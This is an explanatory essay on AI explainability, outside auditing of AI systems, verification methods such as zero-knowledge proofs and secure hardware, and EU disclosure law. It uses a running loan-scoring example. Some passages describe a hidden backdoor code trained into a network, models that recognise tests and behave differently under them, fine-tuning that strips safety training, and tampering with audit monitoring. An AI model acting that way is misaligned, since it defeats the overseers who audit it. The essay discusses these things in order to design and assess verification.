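This reply deals with the word "reason" better than with faithfulness. Baum and colleagues want an explanation to contain the information that actually contributed to the recommendation, and no confabulations. A simpler model built from the outside cannot guarantee that, because it may recommend the same candidates as the original for different reasons. Herbert would then be disputing reasons that played no part in the original recommendation.

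In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Uwe Peters argues that people who give reasons for a decision often try to live up to them afterwards. A loan officer who has told one applicant that he refuses everyone with a missed payment will feel some pressure to refuse the next one too. A program that generates explanations is under no such pressure, so people who hear a reason from it may wrongly expect its later decisions to follow that reason. This seems right. If the software gives a missed payment as its reason, someone should therefore check how it treats other applicants with a missed payment.

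### When the explainer has something to lose

Herbert and the people who supply his software presumably both want him to hire well. Bordt and colleagues call such a situation cooperative, and they think post-hoc explanations can be useful there, as they are to engineers who look for faults in their own models. A refused loan is different, because the applicant may use the explanation against the lender. Their argument against post-hoc explanations in these adversarial situations has four steps:

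1. People want explanations so that they can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time, and for all of these the explanation has to be true.
2. A complicated model has no single true reason for an output, and each method measures something different.
3. Many explanations therefore fit the same decision, and whoever provides the explanation chooses among them.
4. A lender that expects a complaint has no incentive to choose one that would help the applicant.

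The evidence for the third step is strong. Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to one model's prediction about one person's income. A version of SHAP gave great weight to the person's age, while another method put most of the weight on capital gains. On the German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each borrower. Changing the model can also change the explanation. Two models whose predictions about diabetes patients matched 94% of the time could give quite different explanations, even for a patient for whom they made the same prediction.

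Reputation might keep a lender honest if the lender had to explain itself to the same people repeatedly. But most applicants get one refusal and one letter, and they never see the other explanations the lender could have sent.

These experiments used small public datasets, and they show how much freedom companies have but don't measure how often companies abuse it. The argument is also stronger against some uses of explanations than others. An applicant who wants to show that a model discriminates can't rely on reasons the lender picked, but one who wants to know how to get a loan next time can use a counterfactual even if the lender picked it from a hundred, as long as it is true and the lender sticks to it. A regulator could also limit the choice by requiring everyone to use the same method and comparison group. This rule would be somewhat arbitrary, and lenders would still choose their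 models, but they could no longer pick a different method for every awkward case.

Bordt and colleagues would rather have examiners test the model directly than rely on explanations. To check that an explanation has anything to do with the model, an examiner must be able to run the model on her own cases. Once she can do that, she can test it directly, for example by comparing how it treats men and women with the same finances, and no longer needs the lender's explanation. That is good advice for an examiner, but the applicant usually can't run the model and still wants to know why the lender refused her.

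### How far explanation depends on transparency

ISO/IEC's specification on explainability lists "transparency requirements" among the technical constraints of an explanation method, and rightly treats them as varying between methods. It helps to separate what the explainer needs from what an outsider needs to check the result.

| Explanation | To produce it | To check it from outside |
|---|---|---|
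| Feature attribution | Running the model many times, usually with records of a comparison group | The same, and knowing which group and method the explainer chose |
| Counterfactual | Running the model many times | Running it once, with the altered facts |
| Mechanistic interpretability | The weights, and the values inside the network during a run | The same, and the exact prompt |
| Written reasoning | The text | Tests of whether the answer depends on the text, and facts about how the developer trained the model |

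If the lender runs the model itself, it already has everything in the middle column, so it can produce any of these explanations without disclosing anything else. Transparency matters once someone doubts the explanation, and an applicant who has been refused has good reason to doubt it.

How much the lender has to disclose depends on the method. Checking a counterfactual requires one run of the model, whereas checking a claim about a network's internals requires access to nearly everything the owner has. The applicant might benefit most from a web page where she can change her own figures and see the new result. If the page ran the lender's real model, she could try every row in the table of changes, and the lender would no longer decide which changes she hears about.

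## What access do third parties need, and how can they check what they are told?

If the lender let applicants try out its model on a web page, they would still have to trust that the page ran the same model that had refused them. How much outsiders must take on trust depends on their access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds:

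- With *black-box* access, people can enter inputs and see the outputs.
- With *grey-box* access, they also see some of what happens inside, such as the probability a chatbot gave to each possible next word.
- With *white-box* access, they can inspect all the weights and calculations, and can train the model further.
- With *outside-the-box* access, they learn how the company built and uses the system, for example from its training data, documents and internal test results.

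Different outsiders need different kinds.

| Access | Who mainly needs it | A question it could settle about the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Applicants, journalists | What does the lender say its software does? |
| Queries | Applicants, consumer groups, researchers | Would a man with the same finances get the loan? |
| Weights and internal calculations | Specialist auditors, government AI institutes | Does the network work out an applicant's ethnicity from her postcode? |
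| Records and staff | Regulators, courts, auditors | Which version of the model ran on the day of the refusal, and did an officer look at the file? |

An auditor could not tell from the weights of the lender's network how often loan officers overrule it, so access to the weights does not replace access to the lender's records and staff.

### What queries can and cannot establish

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, which means they can submit inputs and see the outputs. This lets them observe how the system behaves instead of relying on documents that describe it. For example, a consumer group could submit 1,000 invented applications twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and count how many results changed. The same test works on a formula or a neural network, and the owner risks less than it would by handing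 over the weights.

Queries can reveal every parameter of a simple model. Someone who knew that the lender's formula adds a constant to three weighted inputs would need only four queries. An applicant with zeros for all three inputs scores 20, which is the constant, and changing one input at a time gives the three weights.

A large network has far too many possible inputs to test them all. Suppose a dishonest programmer writes software that approves any application with a secret code of 12 letters and digits in the "employer" field. There are about 4.7 billion billion such codes, so an outsider who tried a million every second could need 150,000 years to find the right one. Someone with the source code might find the trick in minutes. If the programmer had trained the trick into a neural network instead, it could be hard to find even in the weights, but an auditor could at least use them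 to calculate which changes to an input change the output most.

Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries can show that a fault exists, but showing that there is none requires further assumptions. Their example is a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. An auditor who can only ask questions can collect conversations in which it doesn't. An auditor with white-box access can also train a simple program to predict the user's politics from the chatbot's internal calculations. If the program fails, the chatbot probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This is better evidence than the conversations alone, though the program may have missed the pattern.

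Auditors who only query a model can also miss abilities that its developer has suppressed but not removed. Researchers have almost entirely undone the safety training of language models by training them further on a few harmful examples. Anyone who stole the weights could do the same, so an auditor has to try this further training to find out how dangerous a theft would be.

Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim is nearly true of the lender's formula, but not of a large network with rare or deliberately hidden faults.

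### Records and interviews

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) provides interview questions for everyone involved with a system, from managers to the people it affects. Assessors combine the answers with a rubric of good practice for each stage, from the decision to build the system to monitoring it in use. Kim and colleagues call this *assurance* because it also covers how people produced the system's results, whereas they use *audit* for an assessment that looks mainly at the results after release.

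The researchers tried their own method on a private firm's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. The method revealed problems specific to each system. However, they applied it to only these two cases and did not test whether better processes lead to better results.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier auditing* means checking the safety and security claims of the companies with the most advanced models, using information they don't publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

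| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of a system, some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Some model internals, training logs, decision records, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs, and problems in areas the auditors did not sample |
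| AAL-3 | Several years, probably millions a year | All weights and training data, continuous monitoring | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, probably millions a year | Tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice, tests of the hardware | New methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The costs are rough estimates. In January 2026, the paper described AAL-1 as achievable, AAL-2 as expected to be achievable by the middle of the year, and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time.

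An audit's findings can be correct for the system it examined but not hold for the company as a whole. The paper calls this an "abstraction error". For example, auditors might test the public chatbot while the company runs a riskier version internally, or the company might give the chatbot a new tool the week after the audit. Parts that are safe separately can also be dangerous together, and safeguards on the public service don't help if thieves can copy the weights from a poorly secured server.

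### What evaluators saw in the autumn of 2026

METR, a non-profit evaluator, had two quite different kinds of access to Anthropic within a few weeks. One review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, but it didn't, and it didn't remove anything.

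Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a METR team will get "employee-like access". The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic gave up its right to block publication, but can still demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data.

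Access to a private report can give outsiders details that the public version leaves out. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than double. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may have been accurate, but only readers of the private report could see how close the estimate was to double.

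METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted from the public version a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a broader right than the one InternetUA describes. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted evidence.

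On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Six companies are due to hire external auditors by 31 December under an agreement with the White House. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

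### Checking a model by random sampling

Suppose the lender publishes its formula but secretly uses a different one that gives another result for 1% of applications. An outsider can send random applications and compare the results with the published formula. Each query has a 99% chance of missing the difference, so the chance that 300 queries all miss it is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

If all 300 results match, the outsider can be about 95% confident that the two models differ on less than 1% of applications. Lowering that limit to 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 matching results, and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000.

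Random queries are a poor way to find a rule that affects few people. If a lender secretly refuses everyone from one postcode, and 1 in 1,000 applicants lives there, 300 random queries miss the rule 74% of the time. An outsider who already suspected a rule against that postcode could find it with a handful of queries.

The calculation also assumes that the lender treats test queries like real ones. In the diesel scandal, the cars' software detected the official emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly during it. A lender that recognised a consumer group's queries could answer them with the published formula, and no number of queries would reveal the switch. Chatbots are even harder to compare, because the same model can give different answers to the same question.

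### Committing to a model

A *cryptographic commitment* stops the lender from changing its model later without detection:

1. The lender runs the file containing its model through a *hash function*, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. Changing a single parameter gives a completely different fingerprint.
2. It publishes the fingerprint and keeps the model secret.
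3. When a dispute arises, it shows the model to an auditor, who calculates the fingerprint again and compares.

Finding a second model with the same fingerprint should be practically impossible, but someone may be able to work out a small model from its fingerprint. If the lender's four parameters were whole numbers between −50 and 50, there would be about 104 million combinations, and an ordinary computer could test them all in minutes to find the one that matched. The lender can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before calculating the fingerprint.

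Once the lender has committed to a model, it can't present a different one as its own. But it could still have used another model to refuse the applicant, and in step 3 it has to show the model to somebody.

### Proving a result without showing the model

A *zero-knowledge proof* can remove both problems. The owner convinces an auditor that a statement about the committed weights is true, and the auditor learns nothing else about the weights and does not have to repeat the calculation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes this idea and applies it to training.

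The lender's formula is simple enough to show how this can work:

1. The lender locks each parameter *a* by calculating gᵃ × hʳ. Here g and h are public numbers, and r is a random number that the lender keeps secret and changes for each parameter. The lender keeps only the remainder after dividing the result by a huge prime number. It publishes the four locked parameters, and nobody can read 20, 4, 3 or −15 from them.
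2. Multiplying locked numbers adds up what is inside them, because gᵃ × gᵇ = gᵃ⁺ᵇ.
3. The applicant has 2 years in her job, €30,000 and 1 missed payment. She multiplies together one copy of the locked 20, two of the locked 4, three of the locked 3 and one of the locked −15. The result is a locked version of 20 + 8 + 9 − 15 = 22.
4. The lender tells her the sum of the random numbers in that product. She locks 22 herself, using this sum as r, and checks that she gets the same result.

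The proof shows her that the committed formula gives 22 for her facts, without revealing its parameters or anything else beyond the score. The lender could cheat only by solving a mathematical problem that the method assumes is too hard.

A neural network also multiplies hidden numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, which requires much more demanding mathematics. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) stated in February that the best zero-knowledge methods were still thousands of times slower than running a language model. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an older system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model.

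In November Anthropic and outside researchers released FlashProve, which proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the figures:

| Step | Time or size |
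|---|---|
| Committing to the weights, once per model | About 39 minutes |
| Proving, on one H100 graphics chip | About 110 tokens a second |
| Proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof on an ordinary processor | 17 to 21 seconds |
| Extra computing compared with running the model | About 72 times per chip, or 94 under heavy load |

At 110 tokens a second, proving 1,024 tokens takes about nine seconds. If proving a reply takes 72 times the usual computing, a provider could prove a random 1% of replies instead of all of them, which would add 72% to its total computing. The provider must not know in advance which replies customers will pick, or it could use the right model only for those.

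The team wrote computer-checked proofs that the method is sound, but does not guarantee that its paper, the version of the method used in the proofs and the working code match exactly. People still have to compare the three by hand.

Some methods save effort by checking less. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes a protocol that commits to a record of the whole calculation in about 6 milliseconds, then opens a single path through the network for inspection. Checking takes only 12 milliseconds, but the checker sees the weights along that path and learns nothing about the rest of the calculation. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) splits a proof into one part for each layer of the network, so an auditor with limited resources can start with the most important layers, though the full guarantee requires checking all of them. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses compact fingerprints of a model's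 internal calculations to detect a changed model. This suits open-weight models best, because the checker needs the weights to repeat the calculations.

Knowing which model is running makes other checks more useful. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on verification, notes that an auditor could tell whether a company is still running the version that outsiders tested or a modified one to which the test results no longer apply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that customers could detect a service that secretly answers with a cheaper model.

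### Secure hardware

Some chips can keep a program and its data in a sealed area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to read or change. The chip calculates a fingerprint of what it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. An outsider checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key. If the lender's auditor receives a signed fingerprint along with her test results, she knows which model she tested. This is called *attestation*, and it takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof because the chip runs the model normally.

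Attestation requires the outsider to trust the chip instead of a mathematical proof. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that attestation is available now, but that the guarantee for Nvidia's H100 does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. This gap is serious when the owner under suspicion keeps the chip in its own building. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore lists taking sample chips apart as one of the methods for AAL-4. The paper also reports a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used H100s so that each could keep its own material secret, but the trial involved only small systems that were not in commercial use.

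Like a zero-knowledge proof, attestation covers only the runs someone applies it to. The lender could test one model on the secure chip and use a different model on another computer to refuse applicants.

### Testing whether a text was in the training data

A novelist who has no access to a developer's training data can try a *membership test*. Models usually predict text better if they have trained on it, so the simplest test is to measure the model's loss on a page of her novel. A low loss suggests that the page was in the data, but clichés also have a low loss. One improvement is to compare the loss with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the page, since predictable text shrinks more.

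Researchers often score such tests by AUC, the chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen text from the data above a randomly chosen text that wasn't in it. A coin flip has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test has an AUC of 1.

| Source | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues, 2024 | Up to 12 billion parameters | Most tests barely better than guessing |
| Hayes and colleagues, 2025 | Up to 1 billion parameters | AUC below 0.7 in practical settings |
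| *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks*, 2026 | Language models after further training on a smaller dataset | AUC of 0.49 to 0.59 for standard tests |

Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used one of the strongest known tests for whether a model was trained on a particular text. The tester trains many reference models, some with the text and some without, and checks which group the model being tested resembles. Training the reference models costs more than most novelists could afford.

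*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates tests for whether a text was in a model's training data. When the researchers allowed a false alarm for 10% of the texts that were not in the data, the best standard test caught 17.5% of those that were. Out of 1,000 texts of each kind, it would correctly flag 175 and wrongly flag 100. If only 100 texts had been in the data and 1,000 had not, it would correctly flag 17 or 18 and still wrongly flag 100, so most accusations based on it would be false.

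Even these results can overstate how well a test works. Duan and colleagues warned that if the texts from the training data are older than the others, a test may succeed by detecting the date. In 2024, Pratyush Maini and colleagues proposed combining evidence from many passages, which works better than judging one. But the novelist would then need comparable writing that the developer cannot have seen, such as unpublished drafts. A positive result would not show whether the developer had a licence, and a negative result would be very weak evidence that the developer had not used the novelist's work.

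### Checking the wrong property

The lender could prove that its formula does not use the applicant's sex even if the formula refuses 20% of reliable women and 10% of reliable men, so the proof would not be evidence of equal treatment. Likewise, a proof of the applicant's score would still be valid if the missed payment belonged to someone else. Interval arithmetic can prove a bound on a network's outputs, but this helps only if someone has chosen a bound that matters.

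Perhaps nobody knows which property to check in the most advanced models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" too early. Companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. A model might do well on a safety test because it was trained to pass that test. FlashProve could establish which model had passed, but that would not help much if the test measured the wrong thing.

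These methods are still useful because, once people have agreed on a property such as "no missed payment ever raises a score", verification means outsiders don't have to rely on the company's word that it holds. People still have to choose which property to check, and the company should not make that choice alone.

### Reasons to restrict access

Apart from trade secrets, which mostly concern courts, owners have four main reasons to limit what outsiders can see.

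Access can let outsiders copy a model. Four queries are enough for the lender's formula. Rivals can imitate much larger models by training their own on those models' answers, and anyone with the weights has the model itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions thefts of research secrets from at least two leading companies. Casper and colleagues argue, however, that staff may be a bigger risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire employees away.

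A loan applicant who knows the lender's formula might exaggerate her years in the job if she thinks nobody will check. She might also start paying her bills on time, which is what the lender wants. The lender therefore has more reason to keep secret the parts of the formula that use easily faked facts than the rest of it. Similarly, a developer that knows an auditor's questions beforehand can train its model on them, so auditors also have to keep some of their questions secret.

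Borrower records contain personal data, such as debts and incomes. A regulator may need them to check for discrimination, but a loan applicant doesn't need other people's records, and publishing them would harm the borrowers.

Disclosure can weaken security, because a detailed account of a chatbot's safety filters can help people get around them. Evaluators with deep access are also targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public models in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data, but failed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

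All four reasons justify keeping some things from the public, but not from everyone. The lender could publish its error rates, let anyone submit a limited number of invented applications, and show the borrower records only to a regulator. For more sensitive material, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or having them work on the company's premises under confidentiality agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who work on location at nuclear sites.

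A drawback of tiered access is that people in the outer tier get a verdict and have to trust whoever reached it, as readers of METR's redacted assessment must. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That could well be true, but readers cannot check it. Cotra objects that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements, since other researchers need the evidence to find out where a judgement went wrong.

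Tiered access is still better than a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing, provided that the company doesn't control both who enters the inner tier and what they may say afterwards. A useful minimum is METR's right to disclose that important evidence is missing. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and proposes giving full reports to company boards, and in some cases to regulators, and setting up a body to supervise the auditors.

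### Seeing is not the same as having power

*Seeing without Knowing* (2018), by the media and technology scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, questions whether being able to see into a system is enough to hold it to account. If people who see a wrong can't change it, disclosure can make them more cynical without correcting the wrong. Ananny and Crawford also reject the choice between complete secrecy and complete openness. They would examine the people, rules and software together and ask who can change them, instead of looking only inside the algorithm.

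Outsiders who can check a decision may still be unable to change it. A loan applicant could have the scoring formula, a zero-knowledge proof of her score and a signed fingerprint from the chip that calculated it, but if the lender hears no appeals and no other bank will take her, she still has no loan. Specialists can face a similar limit. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. METR can publish that disagreement but cannot order the company to act on it.

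Even people with the power to fix a problem need to be able to see it, so Ananny and Crawford's argument is not a reason to disclose less. In the Austrian credit-scoring case, the data protection authority had the legal power to act, but it first had to find out how the rejection had happened.

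## Does the law ask for disclosure or for explanation?

A law that requires "transparency" may require an organisation to disclose something or to make someone understand it. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, leans towards understanding. One of its recitals treats information as transparent only if it is concise, easy to find and easy to understand. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help people interpret a law but are not legally binding.

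Recital 27 of the EU's AI Act uses "transparency" to cover "appropriate traceability and explainability", telling people when they are dealing with AI, informing the organisations that use a system about its capabilities and limits, and informing affected people about their rights. The recital treats explainability as part of transparency, whereas Baum separates the two. A company can meet one of the Act's "transparency obligations" just by telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot.

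*Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) traces much of the confusion about transparency to different purposes. Researchers who build explanation tools tend to treat transparency as a property of an algorithm that is valuable in itself, while lawmakers want it as a means to ends such as holding a company accountable. What a law requires therefore depends a good deal on who is supposed to use the information.

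| Law | What the organisation must provide | Who receives it | Disclosure or explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 (EU) | A copy of someone's personal data, and the logic of automated decisions about them | That person, on request | Disclosure of the data, explanation of the logic |
| AI Act, Article 13 (EU) | Instructions for a high-risk system and its output | The organisation that uses the system | Disclosure, and arguably explanation |
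| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | The system's role in a decision, and the decision's main elements | An affected person, on request | Both |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 (EU) | The facts and the rule behind the removal of a post or account, and whether software was involved | The user, and in part a public database | Both |
| Regulation B (US) | The principal reasons for refusing credit | The applicant | Explanation |
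| Automated-decision rules (California) | A notice before use, and the logic and outcome on request | The person concerned | Both |
| Training-data laws (EU, California) | A summary of the data | The public | Disclosure |

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading judgment on what people can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman called CK in the court papers. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which indicated that she could not afford the contract.

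CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from telling her anything more. It had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, and had sent her a score suggesting that her credit standing was very good.

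In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the company had broken the GDPR. The ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet sent nothing further, and the city authorities in Vienna, who were supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that CK had already received enough. She went to court again. The administrative court in Vienna asked an expert what the company would have to hand over, and the expert listed four items:

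- the personal data about CK that went into the calculation
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the company gave her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data get the same value, as when a formula treats everyone aged 30 to 39 alike.

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what the company told her. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires. The SCHUFA judgment, which dealt with when a credit score counts as an automated decision, had not settled this question. The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK had won her case.

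### What counts as "meaningful information"

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) recounts that some scholars read this as only a limited right to be informed, and others as a full right to an explanation. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, which is not binding. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Selbst and Powles argued in 2017 that the question was badly framed, because the GDPR's rights together made an explanation necessary in practice.

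The Court of Justice found "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. It reasoned that the GDPR lets people contest certain automated decisions and give their point of view, and that they can't do either effectively without understanding the reasons. The judges also compared translations of the GDPR, which describe the required information as useful in Dutch and Portuguese, relevant in Romanian, and significant in Spanish and Polish. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so a company can't choose to meet only the easiest one.

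The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because people could not readily understand them. The person must be able to tell which of her data the company used, however complicated the calculation was. For a credit profile like CK's, the Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the judges did not use the term.

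They did not adopt the expert's list. CK could check the data about herself under another part of Article 15, which entitles people to a copy of their data. If the company had sent her one profile and given the operator a different one, she was also entitled to the operator's copy and to an explanation of how the company had arrived at that profile.

Lawyers have summarized the judgment differently. CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025) sums it up as "Don't disclose the algorithm, explain it", while Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025) tells companies to provide detailed information on "the data and formulas". The CMS version is closer to what the Court wrote, though the judgment does not forbid a company from disclosing its formula as well.

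### What the lender would have to write

The lender's formula is simple enough that some applicants could work out their own scores from it. But a letter with only the formula would not tell an applicant which facts the lender had entered for her. A better letter would state that the software used her two years in the job, her income of €30,000 and one missed payment, and that she scored 22 when she needed 40. It would add that she would still have been 3 points short without the missed payment, but that five more years in the job would have got her the loan. Such a letter would take about four sentences and would probably satisfy the Court.

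If the lender used a large neural network, publishing its billion parameters would fail the test, and the fact that nobody understands them would be no excuse. The lender could still list the data it used and run the network on altered applications to find a few changes that would have led to approval. Such changes may not reveal the principles that the network "actually applied", because an applicant who learns that €60,000 more income would have been enough still does not know what the network did with her income. But the Court was willing to accept this kind of information, so a lender can probably comply without being able to explain its network's inner workings. A stricter reading of "actually applied" would make many networks hard to use lawfully for automated lending.

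The right also depends on the system's role in the decision. The Court was interpreting it for decisions based solely on automated processing. A lender whose officers examine every file, and often disagree with the software, could argue that its decisions are not solely automated.

### Who weighs a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would compromise a company's trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exception, because authorities must weigh the competing interests case by case and a country cannot settle the outcome in advance. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or someone else's personal data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then decides how much the person may see, but concern for trade secrets must not lead to a refusal of all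 information.

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known in the relevant trade, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A lender that claimed secrecy for its 15-point deduction would have to show the formula to the authority. The authority might decide that the applicant needs only the letter described above. If the letter contradicted the score, as in CK's case, the authority would have good reason to let the applicant see more.

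This arrangement gives an applicant an independent reader who can compare the explanation with the formula, a check that no letter could provide. But it works only if the lender claims secrecy or the applicant complains. A lender that sends a plausible but false letter and never mentions trade secrets may escape notice. The Court also said little about how to weigh the interests, so authorities in different countries may well weigh them differently.

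### What the AI Act requires for lenders and applicants

The AI Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed, from the *deployer*, which uses it. If the lender buys its scoring software, the supplier is the provider and the lender is the deployer. Annex III of the Act lists software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when it is used to detect fraud.

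The Act might not cover the lender's formula. Under the Act's definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. A recital excludes systems that only carry out rules people have written. If an expert chose the four parameters by hand, the formula is probably outside the Act. The case for covering it is stronger if a program learned the parameters from borrower records.

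Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and known risks, among other things. The lender would learn how reliable the scores are from them, but the applicant would receive nothing. In Baum's terms, this is not transparency, because the lender is not a third party.

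Under Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, a person subject to a decision based on the output of a system in Annex III can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

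This right fills a gap in the GDPR because it does not require the decision to be fully automated. If an officer refused the loan after seeing a score of 22, the applicant could ask what part the score played in the refusal. An answer such as "our software supports our officers" should not be enough, though no court has yet settled how much detail a "clear and meaningful" answer needs. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the applicant would probably rely on the GDPR if the refusal were fully automated.

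### Does Article 13 demand explainability?

Researchers disagreed about this while the Act was still a draft. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt and colleagues wrote that the draft arguably contained no duty to make even high-risk systems explainable. It required that deployers be able to interpret the output, and a recital called for only "a certain degree" of transparency, which documents and instructions could provide. They noted that requiring people to be able to trace all the processing would rule out black boxes in areas such as health care.

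Gyevnar and colleagues read the same draft differently. They count the instructions as an explanation, because the instructions must describe the system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations before anyone uses it. They also point to Article 14, on human oversight, which requires that people be able to interpret the output correctly and mentions "interpretation tools and methods". In their view, this seems to require explanations after individual decisions as well.

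Part of the disagreement is about what "explainability" means. A manual that gives the software's error rate for self-employed applicants explains something about the system, so Gyevnar and colleagues can call it explainability. But it doesn't explain why one applicant scored 22, and an explanation of that kind is closer to what Bordt and colleagues mean.

The final text partly supports both sides. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable". This wording does not appear to create a general duty to build such an ability. Bordt and colleagues therefore seem to have the better reading of Article 13 taken alone, though a system that nobody can interpret may still fail the human oversight requirement.

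The lender would owe the applicant an explanation under Article 86, but its supplier could argue that Article 13 did not require software that can produce one. A careful lender would settle this in its contract with the supplier before buying.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the Act's dates in July 2026. Lawmakers attributed the changes to delays in setting technical standards and establishing national authorities.

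| Provision | Applied or was due from | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13, for uses in Annex III such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13, for AI in products under certain EU safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

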